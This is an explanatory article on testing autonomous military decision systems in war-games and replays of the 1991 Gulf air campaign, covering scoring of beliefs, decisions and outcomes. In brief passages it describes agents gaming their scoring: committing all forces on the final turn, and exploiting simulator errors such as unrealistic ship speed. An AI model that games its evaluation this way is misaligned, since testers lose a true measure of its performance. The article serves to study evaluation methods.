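# Testing autonomous military decision systems in war-games and replays of past campaigns

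## What is tested, and what a war-game or replay can measure

An autonomous decision system is software that interprets a military situation and chooses or recommends actions without step-by-step human instruction. It might use reports from radars, aircraft and headquarters to work out where an enemy division has gone, or propose which airfields to attack the next morning. Before armed forces rely on such software, they can do much of the testing in simulation. One method is a historical replay, in which testers start a simulation from the recorded conditions of a past event, such as the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, and the software decides in place of the people who made the decisions at the time. Another is a war-game, a simulated conflict in which opposing players' decisions shape events and rules or umpires settle the results.

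### From reports to an action

The system takes in reports, some of them late, contradictory or wrong. From these it estimates where each unit is, what condition it is in and what it is likely to do. It then picks an action or offers a commander one or more options. Testers call the system an agent when it acts inside a simulation or game. A belief is whatever the agent represents as true or likely, either as a proposition (the bridge is intact) or as a probability (an 80 per cent chance that the bridge is intact). Some agents go from input to action without stating their beliefs in a readable form, so testers have to question them or infer their beliefs from what they do.

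A weapon's guidance solves a narrower problem, since a homing missile steers towards a target that someone has already selected. US policy classifies weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance, the steering in the last stretch of flight, counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control of target selection.

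Decision systems fit poorly into the Pentagon's categories for autonomous weapons. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, and it does so without assessing the wider campaign. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but finds it unclear where agents that digest intelligence and propose courses of action belong. Such a planning agent may never steer or release a weapon, but it can still shape the choice of targets if a busy staff accepts its proposals. The Pentagon's directive exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, although it does cover weapons whose software cues or ranks targets for an operator. The directive also requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and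 a planning agent outside its scope would not have to meet that particular requirement. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### Belief, decision and outcome

A test can score what the agent believed, what it decided given that belief, or what happened afterwards. An agent can easily do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose an agent has to send a supply convoy over one of two bridges. A fair reading of the reports gives a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has mined the north bridge and a 60 per cent chance for the south bridge, and the routes are otherwise alike. Agents A and B both read the reports this way. A sends its convoy north, where it hits a mine, while B sends its convoy south and it gets through. A score based on arrivals would rank B above A. But A made the better choice on the evidence both had, because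 over a thousand convoys at these odds A would get about 900 across and B about 400.

Agent C garbles the reports, concludes that the north bridge is the dangerous one, and also goes south. It gives the same order as B, which had the right belief but made a poor choice. C's choice was sensible given its belief, but the belief was wrong. Engineers would have to fix different parts of the two agents, and a tester who recorded only the orders could not tell which agent had which fault.

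To score a belief, testers need ground truth, meaning the actual state of the simulated world, not just the part the agent sees. They usually have it because they placed the mines in the simulation themselves. A single mined bridge does not refute a 10 per cent estimate, so they also need many such beliefs and a scoring rule, a formula for grading stated probabilities against the facts. To score a decision, they need to know what the agent believed at the decision point (the moment when it had to act on the information it had so far) and what the commander wanted. If the south road had been much shorter and the commander had put speed above everything, B might have been right.

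Outcomes are the hardest measure to interpret, though they look the easiest to score. Rubel points out in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that thousands of chance events in war are beyond any one commander's control, so "right" decisions do not guarantee success. He gives the example of a board game at the US Naval War College, where he headed the war-gaming department. A small Red force, which scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, rolled four or five such numbers in a row and battered a larger Blue fleet. A Blue player complained that this was a dice game and not a capabilities game. The probability of five in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand. Rubel does not say whether Blue had played well, and nobody could tell from the result. A hundred or a thousand repetitions would have shown that the result was a fluke, but most war-games are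 played only once.

### Replays, games and who settles the result

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines a simulation as a method for running a model over time, and a model as a physical, mathematical or other logical representation of something. American practice classifies simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. A live simulation has real people operating real equipment without a real enemy. A virtual simulation has real people operating simulated equipment, such as a flight simulator. A constructive simulation has simulated people operating simulated equipment, and although real people may enter orders, the program works out the results. The scheme has no category for simulated people operating real equipment, which reasonably describes software flying an actual jet.

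A historical replay is usually constructive. Testers set the forces, positions and weather from the record, and at each decision point they give the agent the reports that had reached headquarters by that hour. As long as the agent does what the historical commanders did, testers can check its beliefs against what historians have since established. They can also compare its choices with the real ones, though agreement proves little by itself, since the real commanders could have been mistaken or lucky. If the agent orders a raid that nobody flew, the replay enters a counterfactual branch, the part after the agent departs from what people historically did. No record exists for this branch, so the simulation alone supplies the enemy's reply, the losses, and even the next batch of reports. The record can support a claim that the agent located the enemy's missile launchers sooner than the staff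 of the day, but a claim that it would have won the campaign a week earlier depends on the simulation.

A war-game has no historical record to draw on, and it has more parts than a replay. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), from CNA, a research organisation that works with the US Navy, divides a game into elements that include the scenario, database, models, rules, participants and analysis. Designers commonly restrict what players know. The glossary at opanalytics.ca describes games in which participants get only the information they might reasonably expect in the real world from their own forces, allies or surveillance. The game then needs a way to track the true situation and decide the results of the players' moves. Deciding the results is called adjudication, and it can be done by umpires, rules or software.

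How much a result means depends on how the game is adjudicated. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, play strictly follows rules for movement, detection and combat. If those rules represent reality well, an analyst can treat the game as "artificial military history" and trace the outcome back to its causes. In a freely assessed game, the umpires use judgment. They may need a certain situation by the afternoon to meet the sponsor's objectives, so they work out a plausible way for it to have come about. Such games are good for finding flaws in a plan, but they cannot show who would win, so a software agent's victory in one is almost useless as a measure of the agent.

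### Human players and software players

Definitions of a war-game differ over whether the players must be people. Peter Perla's 1990 definition required only players representing the opposing sides. By 2007, according to opanalytics.ca, Perla had changed this to "a human player or players". GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon war-gaming by the audit office of the US Congress, follows the joint doctrine of the American services, under which people make the decisions and respond to the consequences. A joint definition from 2006 required only opposing forces and a set of rules, data and procedures. Rubel adopts Perla's 1990 wording but requires human players, and calls it a common misconception that computer simulations are war-games.

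Practitioners who insist on human players mostly do so because they want to study human choice. The U.S. Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) calls a game a tool for exploring and informing human decision-making. GAO reports that the Army's analysis centre uses games to bring out the parts of a problem that depend on people being subjective and at times irrational. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* argues similarly that one can model the flight of a ball very well and still know next to nothing about soccer.

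Rubel also borrows an argument from the analyst John Hanley. Some military problems have unknowns whose probabilities can be calculated, such as whether a submarine is in a given patch of sea. War as a whole is less structured, because nobody can fully list the elements that matter, which include the decision makers' perceptions and values. Only a loosely structured tool suits such a problem. In a war-game, a human player can propose a move that the designers never thought of, and an umpire can rule on it, whereas a software player in a closed simulation can surprise people only by how it uses the moves its programmers provided.

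When software replaces a player, the event becomes a test of the software rather than research into how officers think, and any humans on the other side become part of the test conditions. If software replaces every player, the event is a constructive simulation by Rubel's standard, whatever the organisers call it.

Replacing human players with software removes some old distortions. Rubel describes Red players who resent the umpires' limits on them and stop trying, and players of all kinds who take more risks than they would with lives at stake, partly because nothing follows the last move. Software does not become resentful and stop trying. But an agent that has learned to maximise its score at the final move also has no reason to consider what would follow, so it has an incentive to commit its whole force on the last turn unless the score penalises this.

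The main advantage of these tests is that they can be repeated many times. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared software players over 100,000 games for each model. Some players followed scripts, while others were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a score. A hybrid used a learned agent for high-level decisions and scripts for lower-level tasks. Black's most ambitious design, a hierarchy of learned agents modelled on a military chain of command, did not improve performance in its first tests, a result that ten games could hardly have established.

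Running a war-game many times reduces the effect of luck on the results, but it does not correct errors in the simulation. The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes random error, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic error, which stays the same. If a simulation lets ships sail faster than real ones can, an agent may learn to win by using the extra speed, and it will keep winning that way even if the test runs 100,000 games.

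### What carries over to real use

One question applies to every test of this kind: from what testers observed in the simulation, what may they infer about performance in use?

Rubel observes that the battles in a command-and-control game are imaginary, but the staffs really do pass messages and make decisions. Analysts can therefore treat data about the staff work much like experimental data, but they have to handle information from the simulated fighting differently. The same seems to hold for an agent, which really does read reports and make choices, although the consequences are simulated. This is a good reason to give scores for beliefs and decisions more weight than victories. However, the reports are simulated too, and an agent that copes with tidy messages in a game may do worse with those of a real headquarters under jamming.

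The Department of Defense requires three checks for the simulated part. Verification determines whether a simulation matches its developer's own description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. These checks cover the simulation, not the agent inside it, and they do not transfer between purposes, so a simulation accredited for training pilots is not thereby accredited for testing a planning agent. Approving the agent requires a broader argument. Engineers often present this as an assurance case, which sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two.

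The Department of Defense's manual for testers adds restrictions that strongly affect war-games and replays. A model may be valid under some conditions and not others. Testers may not validate it with the data used to build or fit it, so if modellers tuned their loss rates to a past campaign, a good match with that campaign is no evidence that the model is right. Where no live data exist, as is mostly the case for a future war between large powers, testers must discuss results in light of the model's limitations, and the lack of data may rule out accreditation altogether.

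In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, Blue was on the brink of war and needed very fast decisions to avoid catastrophic losses. A small cell of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, gave quick, aggressive approvals. Blue's commanders struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the post-game assessment was that fast, networked command was very valuable. Rubel rejects that conclusion because the leadership cell was too unrealistic to support any such assessment. A test of a decision agent can go wrong in the same way if its simulated superiors approve all its proposals within minutes.

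## Turning the 1991 air campaign into a test

The 1991 air campaign suits a historical replay because it was short, had a clear start and finish, and produced two large official evaluations. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) is a multi-volume study that civilian and military analysts began within months of the war. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) checked claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about their weapons, for members of Congress deciding what to buy next. Both describe gaps in the data, so a tester cannot treat either as a complete set of correct answers.

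It is unclear whether any published study has run a modern agent through this campaign. The tests below are therefore proposals, and none of the figures comes from a software agent.

### The campaign in outline

A US-led Coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991, five months after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and stopped on 28 February. The main ground campaign took up only the last 100 hours of those 43 days. GAO counts about 40,000 air-to-ground sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and 50,000 support sorties, such as refuelling and jamming. The U.S. Air Force survey groups the strategic targets into leadership, telecommunications, electricity, oil, railways and bridges, military storage, Scud missiles, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These targets received only about 15 per cent of the strikes, and Iraq's ground forces received a far larger share. Iraqi air defences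 shot down some 38 Coalition combat aircraft, while Coalition aircraft shot down 33 Iraqi ones. The survey gives this comparison as an example of an absurd measure, because it makes the air war look like a rough draw even though Iraqi pilots are known to have attempted only two strikes on ground targets, and Coalition fighters shot down the aircraft in both.

### Building the replay

The tester first chooses decision points. A useful one has a dated order, a real alternative to that order, and a later discovery that bears on the choice. One example is the evening of 16 January, when planners had to divide the first night's aircraft among more targets than they could hit. Another is the period in early February when Iraqi tank losses were lagging behind the plan.

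Everything then needs a time stamp on a single clock, because the sources define days differently. The busiest day for Iraqi missiles had 14 launches by Riyadh time but only ten by Greenwich time, and the first "day" of the Coalition's daily flying schedule contained two nights. Mixing up the clocks could give an agent a report six hours early, an advantage no commander had.

The next step is to limit the agent's information to what was known at the hour of each decision. Deleting documents with later dates is not enough, because labels can also contain later knowledge. Coalition aircraft bombed Ash Sharqat as a suspected missile facility, and analysts seem to have understood its part in Iraq's nuclear programme only at the very end of the war or afterwards. A target list that labels the site "nuclear" would give the agent that later knowledge. The depot at Khamisiyah was not on the wartime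 list of nuclear, biological and chemical targets, according to GAO, although UN inspectors later found evidence that chemical weapons had been there during the campaign. The simulation must therefore include the depot but leave it off the agent's list.

The tester must also withhold analysis that nobody had done at the time. The Department of Defense's *TAB C*, an annex on modelling from a later Pentagon investigation, records that the Air Force found no sign of any wartime forecast of what bombing Iraq's chemical stores might release. An agent with a modern plume model would therefore have an easier problem than the planners did. Official histories are also unsafe as inputs, even those published soon after the war. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaching Globally, Reaching Powerfully* (1991) reports that Iraq had about 1,200 Scud-type missiles, but it was published that September and does not establish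 what a planner believed in January. Editing the inputs also does not remove what a language model may have learned about the war in training, which a later section discusses.

Setting the opponent's behaviour is harder. The survey's staff had few high-level Iraqi documents and only limited interrogations of prisoners, and they call Iraqi plans and intentions the most serious gap in their knowledge. As long as the agent follows history, the tester can script the Iraqis to do what they did. Once the agent departs from history, the simulated Iraqis need rules, and the real Iraqis did things that few rule-writers would have thought of. On 19 January the manager of the Nasiriyah power station disconnected his plant from the national grid and shut it down, although bomb damage had not yet forced him to. A simulation that calculated the electricity supply from bomb damage alone would have kept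 the plant running.

When the agent runs, it should state its beliefs before it gives an order, so that it cannot adjust them to suit the order. The tester can then restore the historical situation before the next decision point. This keeps the record usable for the whole campaign, but the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Finally, the tester compares the agent's beliefs and orders with the later record and the commanders' own choices.

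### The hunt for mobile Scud launchers

Iraq had modified its Scuds, which were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, to reach Israel and Saudi Arabia, and could fire them from fixed sites or from vehicles. Air planners hoped that heavy strikes on the fixed sites in the opening hours would largely remove the threat. But much of the mobile force had probably left its bases by the end of August 1990. Analysts had reported the missing vehicles a few at a time, and nobody in Riyadh realized from the reports that the force was dispersing generally. Iraq then fired only from mobile launchers, launching 88 missiles by the survey's count and 86 by the Department of Defense's (1996).

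Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed at least another nine to eleven. Commanders were more careful in public, announcing 16 mobile launchers and 30 fixed ones, according to Time magazine. After the war, UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attack had destroyed even one mobile launcher. Many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, though a handful may have been real, according to the U.S. Air Force survey. By the survey's estimate, Iraq started the war with thirty-odd mobile launchers at most, of which 19 are known to have survived, so the aircrews had claimed more than twice the whole force.

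The scale of the effort behind these claims is hard to establish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. The survey counts about 1,460 strikes, and only about 215 of those reportedly attacked mobile launchers. Much of the difference comes from patrols that found no Scuds and bombed something else.

A good date for a test of belief is 30 January. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, showed reporters a video from an F-15E strike aircraft that day and said it had destroyed at least three launchers, possibly seven. The survey later judged that they were far more likely to have been fuel trucks. The Air Force already had grounds for doubt. In a trial called Touted Gleam in late 1990, crews received the exact coordinates of a real Scud launcher and still found it almost impossible to pick out at night, especially with its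 missile lowered. The tester could give the agent the trial report, the pilots' claims and the log of Iraqi launches, then ask how many launchers still worked. An agent that just added up the claims would do very badly. (The tester would first have to establish whether the staff in Riyadh had seen the trial report, and leave it out if they had not.)

The question is harder than it looks in hindsight because Iraq's launch rate fell, from 4.7 missiles a day in the first week (33 in total) to 1.5 a day over the remaining 36 days (55 in total). The Department of Defense attributed the drop to the intensity of the hunt. That is plausible, according to the survey, but launches were rarest in the third and fourth weeks and then partly recovered. On 10 February an agent could reasonably have taken the lull as a sign that some of the kills were real. A better agent would also have considered that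 the crews might be hiding with their launchers intact, and would have given that explanation more weight as launches increased.

How to score the decision depends on what the commander wanted. Patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to release a weapon in only eight cases. If the aim was to destroy launchers, an agent would have had good reason to move most of these aircraft to other work. But the Coalition also wanted to keep Israel out of the war, and a visible hunt that harassed the launch crews may have helped greatly with that even if it destroyed no launchers. It would be unfair to penalize an agent for ignoring this aim if it was never told about it.

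### Counting destroyed tanks

The air plan called for cutting the strength of Iraq's armour and artillery in the Kuwait theatre by about half before the ground attack. On 23 February, the day before that attack, American agencies disagreed about how far the bombing had got. The survey gives their estimates of Iraqi losses, with the share of the original force in brackets:

| Agency | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery |
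|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command | 1,688 (39%) | 929 (32%) | 1,452 (47%) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 685 (16%) | 373 (13%) | 622 (20%) |
| Central Intelligence Agency | 524 (12%) | 245 (9%) | 255 (8%) |

The agencies counted in different ways. Central Command drew on reports from the Army and Marine headquarters. The Army's staff used pilot reports, cockpit video and imagery, and counted each kill claimed by an A-10 attack aircraft as a third of a kill and each F-111F claim as half. The Washington agencies mostly left out pilot reports and counted what they could clearly see in imagery. Their count was a minimum, because a wrecked tank in its earth shelter often looked undamaged from above. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, lost patience with the percentages and had his staff colour-code each Iraqi division instead, by whether its effectiveness was above 75 per cent,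 between 50 and 75, or below 50.

Later imagery shows that Iraq had 3,475 tanks in the theatre on 15 January, about 800 fewer than the Coalition had thought. The survey also concludes that Central Command overstated the number destroyed by about 300. Subtracting 300 from Central Command's count of 1,688 leaves about 1,390 tanks, or 40 per cent of the true total, against a wartime estimate of 39 per cent. The percentages are close because both wartime counts were too high and the errors cancelled. If a test scored only the percentage, an agent that made the same two mistakes would get full marks.

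Asking for the count and the total separately would expose this, as would asking about particular divisions. In three heavy divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, Central Command credited the bombing with 388 tanks and 142 personnel carriers. Analysts who later reviewed the imagery counted 166 tanks and 203 carriers.

The corrected figures are estimates too. Imagery of the entire theatre exists for 1 March, after the ground war, but not for 24 February, when the ground attack began, so nobody can say exactly which tanks aircraft had destroyed by then. The largest inspection team reached 163 of the 2,633 tanks that the Iraqis had lost or abandoned. The inspection teams estimated that aircraft had hit only 10 to 20 per cent of the tanks they examined, but they saw only the eastern part of the theatre, and prisoners described the heaviest damage further west. A tester would therefore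 have to score an agent against a fairly wide range.

Tank losses may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to the survey, many Iraqi soldiers gave up because they were short of food and water and, after weeks of bombing, thought resistance was futile. It estimates from prisoners' accounts that 84,000 to 100,000 of the roughly 336,000 men in the theatre deserted during the air campaign. An agent could have estimated the tank losses perfectly and still predicted that the front line would fight hard. In the test, the agent should therefore be asked for the probability that a named frontline division would resist, which mattered more to the decision to attack than the number of tanks destroyed.

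A decision point from early February would test whether an agent can devise a new tactic. Pre-war planners had relied heavily on Maverick missiles to destroy armour and had not expected to drop laser-guided bombs on individual tanks. When Iraqi armour losses fell behind expectations, F-111F crews tried this at night, using infrared sensors to find metal that was warmer than the surrounding sand, and losses then rose steadily. An agent could propose the same tactic only if the simulation allowed laser-guided bombs to hit individual tanks, and it would not if the programmers had built in the pre-war plan's assumptions.

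### The Al Firdos bunker

In the early hours of 13 February, two F-117 stealth aircraft dropped laser-guided bombs on the same point on the roof of a bunker in the Ameriyya district of Baghdad where civilians were sheltering. Iraqi sources put the dead at 200 to 300, more than 100 of them children, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *30 Years After Desert Storm* gives 200 to 400.

Planners knew the building as the Al Firdos district bunker, one of ten secondary leadership bunkers in the suburbs of Baghdad. When the war began they did not know its precise role, but they believed it could withstand chemical or nuclear attack, serve as a command post and hold about 1,400 to 1,500 people. For weeks they left all ten alone because they thought nobody was using them, but then their view of this one changed. The U.S. Air Force survey cites an intelligence bulletin of 8 February titled "Possible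 C3 Bunker Activated" (C3 means command, control and communications), but security reviewers deleted the sentence that the bulletin supports.

The Iraqis said families were using the upper level at night. The survey concludes that the bunker was a legitimate military target and that planners had no indication of civilians inside until they saw the television pictures. That may well be right, but the Air Force commissioned the survey, and the conclusion rests heavily on the planners' own wartime files and an interview with one of them.

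Testers could ask an agent to estimate, as of the evening of 12 February, how likely it is that the Iraqi military is using the building and, separately, how likely it is that civilians will be inside at the hour of the attack. Both could be highly likely, so an agent that treats "command post" and "shelter" as mutually exclusive has misunderstood the problem. The reported capacity and the suburban location were known, so an agent could have raised the possibility of families being inside without hindsight. It is much harder to say whether it should have put the chance at five per cent or fifty, because the public version lacks the evidence that made planners think the bunker was active. Testers with access to the classified version could build a fairer replay.

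If the test contained only Al Firdos, an agent that refused to bomb any building would get a perfect score. The tester would also need to include the other nine bunkers, if somebody can establish who was in them at night, and targets where refusing to strike would have done real harm.

The agent might also ask for another night of surveillance instead of choosing. The request is sensible, but no published record shows what observers would have seen at the entrance on the night of 13 February if the building had still been standing. The tester would have to make up the families' arrival or leave it out, and that decision would largely determine whether the agent's caution led to a better outcome.

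The aftermath gives testers a firmer record against which to check an agent's predictions. Schwarzkopf began to review every proposed target in downtown Baghdad himself. Strikes on leadership targets fell sharply for a week, and planners resumed them in earnest only in the last week of the war. Testers could ask an agent beforehand what would follow if it were wrong about who was inside.

### Where the record gives out

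Some of the best records of the campaign are in dispute. The survey's staff thought that the F-117 wing had kept better data than any other Coalition air unit, good enough to follow individual bombs. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor all reported that about 80 per cent of those bombs had hit. GAO compared the reported hits with other evidence, found that some were unsupported and others contradicted, and put the rate at between 41 and 60 per cent. An agent that predicted 55 per cent would be within GAO's range but about 25 points below the Air Force's figure.

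For other aircraft, the survey often could not establish which target a pilot had attacked, with what weapon, or even whether a planned sortie had flown. This problem was worst for the aircraft that hunted Scuds or dropped unguided bombs on Iraqi troops, and two of these three episodes depend on those aircraft. GAO also found problems with the target lists. Planners had not identified all the nuclear, biological and chemical sites, and agencies classified them inconsistently. Wartime assessments held that the bombing had destroyed 16 of 21 such sites, but UN inspectors later visited more than 60 locations in connection with chemical weapons alone.

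Errors in the record also affect the simulator, which uses a hit rate to calculate the result of a raid. If a target needs one hit and two F-117s each drop one bomb, an 80 per cent hit rate gives a 96 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.2²), assuming the bombs hit or miss independently. At GAO's lower figure of 41 per cent, the chance is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.59²). An agent that sent two aircraft to each target could therefore look efficient or careless depending on which hit rate the simulator used.

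Once the agent departs from history, the simulator must supply the enemy's choices as well. On the first night of the war, Coalition aircraft bombed the fixed Scud sites in western Iraq. Iraq never fired from them, and the survey judges that the strikes did nothing to suppress launches. An agent that ignored the sites would therefore seem to have chosen better than the planners, unless Iraq would have used the sites had they survived. The Iraqis may have decided only just before the war to do without them, and might have changed their minds. The agent's score thus depends on a guess about Iraqi intentions, the subject on which the survey had the least evidence. Running the simulation with several different assumptions about Iraq's behavior would at least show how much the score depends on that guess.

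TACWAR and TAC Thunder, which already existed in 1991, could play out such branches and estimate the probable outcome when large forces met. A later section covers how accurate the simulations of this war were. Models of this kind predict losses more reliably than they predict the effect of bombing on a government. Around 2000, Bullock, McIntyre and Hill at the Air Force Institute of Technology addressed the second problem with an agent-based model of airpower's strategic effects, in which many simulated actors follow their own rules and their interactions produce the overall result. These "agents" are part of the simulated world, so a model of this type could provide the setting for testing a decision system, but it is not itself such a test.

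The 1991 record contains little evidence for checking a model of strategic effects. Coalition bombing shut down most of Iraq's commercial electricity within days, partly in the hope of disrupting the leadership's control of its forces. The survey found no hard evidence that the blackout had impeded the leadership or changed how Iraqis felt about the regime. What is known would fit a model in which the blackout slowed Baghdad's orders by a day about as well as one in which it made no difference.

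## Giving an agent partial information and scoring its beliefs

A simulation has to store the exact position of every vehicle, so an agent connected to it can easily get more information than any commander would have. William Branley, a US Army captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, ran into this problem while building a computer-controlled platoon of four tanks to fight human users of NPSNET. In this networked simulator, each user drove a vehicle across a three-dimensional battlefield, and every station broadcast its vehicle's position, speed and heading so that the others could draw it. The platoon's program received these messages too. In *Modeling Observation in Intelligent Agents*, Branley (1992) assumed that a platoon with this information would hit its target every time.

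Culpepper (1992) explained in *Tactical Decision Making in Intelligent Agents*, a companion thesis, that the simulator needs the truth because it acts as referee. But a real crew might be unable to measure the speed of a target five kilometres away, and might know nothing about its ammunition. Branley and Culpepper therefore split the program in two. Branley's observer turned the true state into beliefs, and Culpepper's decision maker worked from those beliefs. The split makes the simulation fairer, and it also lets testers run the same decision rules on good and bad information and record the truth beside each belief.

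### How the observer produced beliefs

Branley did not try to simulate eyes or radar, only what a report might contain. He rated five conditions from 0 to 1: distance, visibility, the observer's judgement, prior knowledge of the target, and equipment such as binoculars. A formula combined them into m, which he treated as the probability of a correct observation. In his trials with imperfect information, visibility and judgement were perfect and the observer had no equipment, so the formula reduces to:

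m = d^(2(1 − k))

k is prior knowledge and d is the distance factor, which for location falls from 1 at 700 metres to 0 at 8,000 metres. For a target 4,307 metres away, d is 0.51, and with k at 0.8 this gives an m of 0.76. The error could then be up to 24 per cent of the range, or 1,034 metres. The program placed the believed target at a random distance within that limit and in a random direction from the true position. Its first belief was 646 metres off.

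Vehicle type is a category and can't be wrong by a percentage, so it needed another method. Branley used Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a group of possibilities without dividing the support among them. In his example the target is a tank. Direct observation gives 0.85 to "tank" and 0.15 to "some other vehicle", meaning a troop carrier, a missile vehicle or a truck. A separate look at its armour gives 0.75 to "armoured" and 0.25 to "truck". The program multiplies each number from the first observation by each number from the second, and assigns the product to the vehicles that fit both descriptions. No vehicle is both a tank and a truck, so it discards that product and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is 0.81 for a tank, 0.14 for another armoured vehicle and 0.05 for a truck. The program then draws one answer at random with these weights, so it mistakes the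 tank for a truck about one time in 20.

Bhargava and Branley developed the idea in a later paper, *Simulating Belief Systems of Autonomous Agents*. The program first determines by chance what the agent's hypothetical sensors detect, then combines the detections with stored knowledge to infer observations and beliefs. The paper compares two ways of choosing a belief when detections conflict, one numerical and the other based on defeasible logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the support in defeasible arguments as tentative, because further information can defeat the conclusion. For example, an agent might have a rule that an armoured vehicle with a large gun is normally a tank, and a more specific rule that overrides it when a sensor detects wheels.

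A numerical method can represent a slight preference for one answer, but someone has to supply the numbers, and there may be little data to base them on. A chain of rules provides reasoning that an officer can check, but it does not by itself produce a probability that a tester could score.

### What the tank trials showed

Branley published three engagements that show the effect of location errors:

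| Prior knowledge (k) | Starting range | Average location error | Range when target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,842 m | 0 m | 1,713 m |
| 0.8 | 4,307 m | 301 m | 966 m |
| 0.3 | 4,344 m | 896 m | 1,824 m |

The averages in the lower two rows cover the first 26 observations. With perfect information, the platoon destroyed its target in about 14 seconds. In the second engagement, the target survived 64 seconds after coming within a similar range. This supports Branley's assumption that perfect information made the platoon too good, although the engagements were not identical and he reports only one at each setting.

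As with the convoys at the two bridges, the results of the second and third engagements are a poor guide to how accurate the platoons' beliefs were. The worst-informed platoon destroyed its target from almost twice as far away as the better-informed one, because its location error happened to be zero when it fired. The better-informed platoon also had the exact location twice without hitting its target. Branley suggests that a small hill or an out-of-date network message may have been the reason.

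He wanted to build an opponent that people could sometimes beat, and he did. He let users set the observer anywhere from always right to always wrong, and did not claim to model the average battlefield observer. For testing a decision system, the main weakness is that errors correct themselves too easily. When a target holds its course, each new belief about its heading falls somewhere between the last belief and the truth. In one run the program guessed the exact heading by luck and then kept it for the next 11 observations. A real observer who has mistaken a fuel truck for a missile launcher may well become more convinced of it. The platoon also received the identity number of every vehicle, so it could never believe there was a target in an empty field.

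### An agent that starts by assuming there is no jamming

Scientists at India's Defence Research and Development Organisation gave a simulated air-defence system explicit beliefs. Das and Mukherjee (2019), in *Agent-Based Decision Making for Integrated Air Defense System*, used a belief–desire–intention design, which stores what the agent takes to be true, what it wants, and the plan it has chosen. One agent runs a surveillance radar and starts with the belief that no jamming has occurred. It compares the number of targets on successive scans:

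relative change = |(n₁ − n₂) / n₁|

If the relative change in the number of targets exceeds 0.5, a threshold that experts chose, the agent concludes that the enemy is jamming the radar. It hops to other frequencies if the change is between 0.5 and 0.75, and switches the radar off if the change is above 0.75. A rise from 10 targets to 18 is a change of 0.8, so if eight aircraft arrived together, the agent would mistake them for heavy jamming and switch the radar off at the start of the raid.

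Das and Mukherjee checked the agent in two ways. One was a logical check for incompatible goals, such as hopping frequency and switching off at the same time. Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, reports no such conflict for the radar agent in 500 runs. An agent could pass this check and still be wrong about the jamming every time.

For the statistical check, Das and Mukherjee fed the agent 500 random target counts, and it reported jamming 231 times. That is 46.2 per cent, the figure in their table, although they write 41 per cent in the text. They note that the proportion is close to the amount of jamming they had added to the simulation as random noise. But an agent could report jamming at the right rate and still pick the wrong moments. To score its belief, a tester would have to label each scan as jammed or clear, then count the missed jamming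 and the false alarms separately.

Das also explained the system's reasoning to users, who found it logical and its conclusions useful. For future work, he proposed evaluating the agents' beliefs and decisions in scenarios resembling Operation Desert Storm, then running air war-games in which experts could change their plans.

### Scoring a probability

The radar agent decides from two scans and a fixed threshold. Bayes' rule also takes account of how likely something was before the latest report. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it is:

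P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, meaning the probability before the evidence arrived, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards.

Take an invented example. An aircraft's sensor picks up contacts in a desert, and 20 per cent of contacts there are missile launchers. The sensor signals a detection for 90 per cent of launchers and, falsely, for 30 per cent of everything else. After a detection, the probability that the contact is a launcher is:

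(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Out of 100 contacts, 20 are launchers, and the sensor detects 18 of them. It also signals a detection for 24 of the other 80, so only 18 of its 42 detections are real, a probability of about 0.43. If launchers made up 2 per cent of contacts, which may be closer to the conditions of the 1991 Scud hunt, the probability that a detection was real would be about 0.06.

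Now suppose an agent sees one detection, says 0.9, and the contact turns out to be a launcher. The agent was still overconfident, because the evidence supported only 0.43. The Brier score, a common scoring rule for probabilities, reveals this only over many cases. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the result o, where o is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false:

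Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

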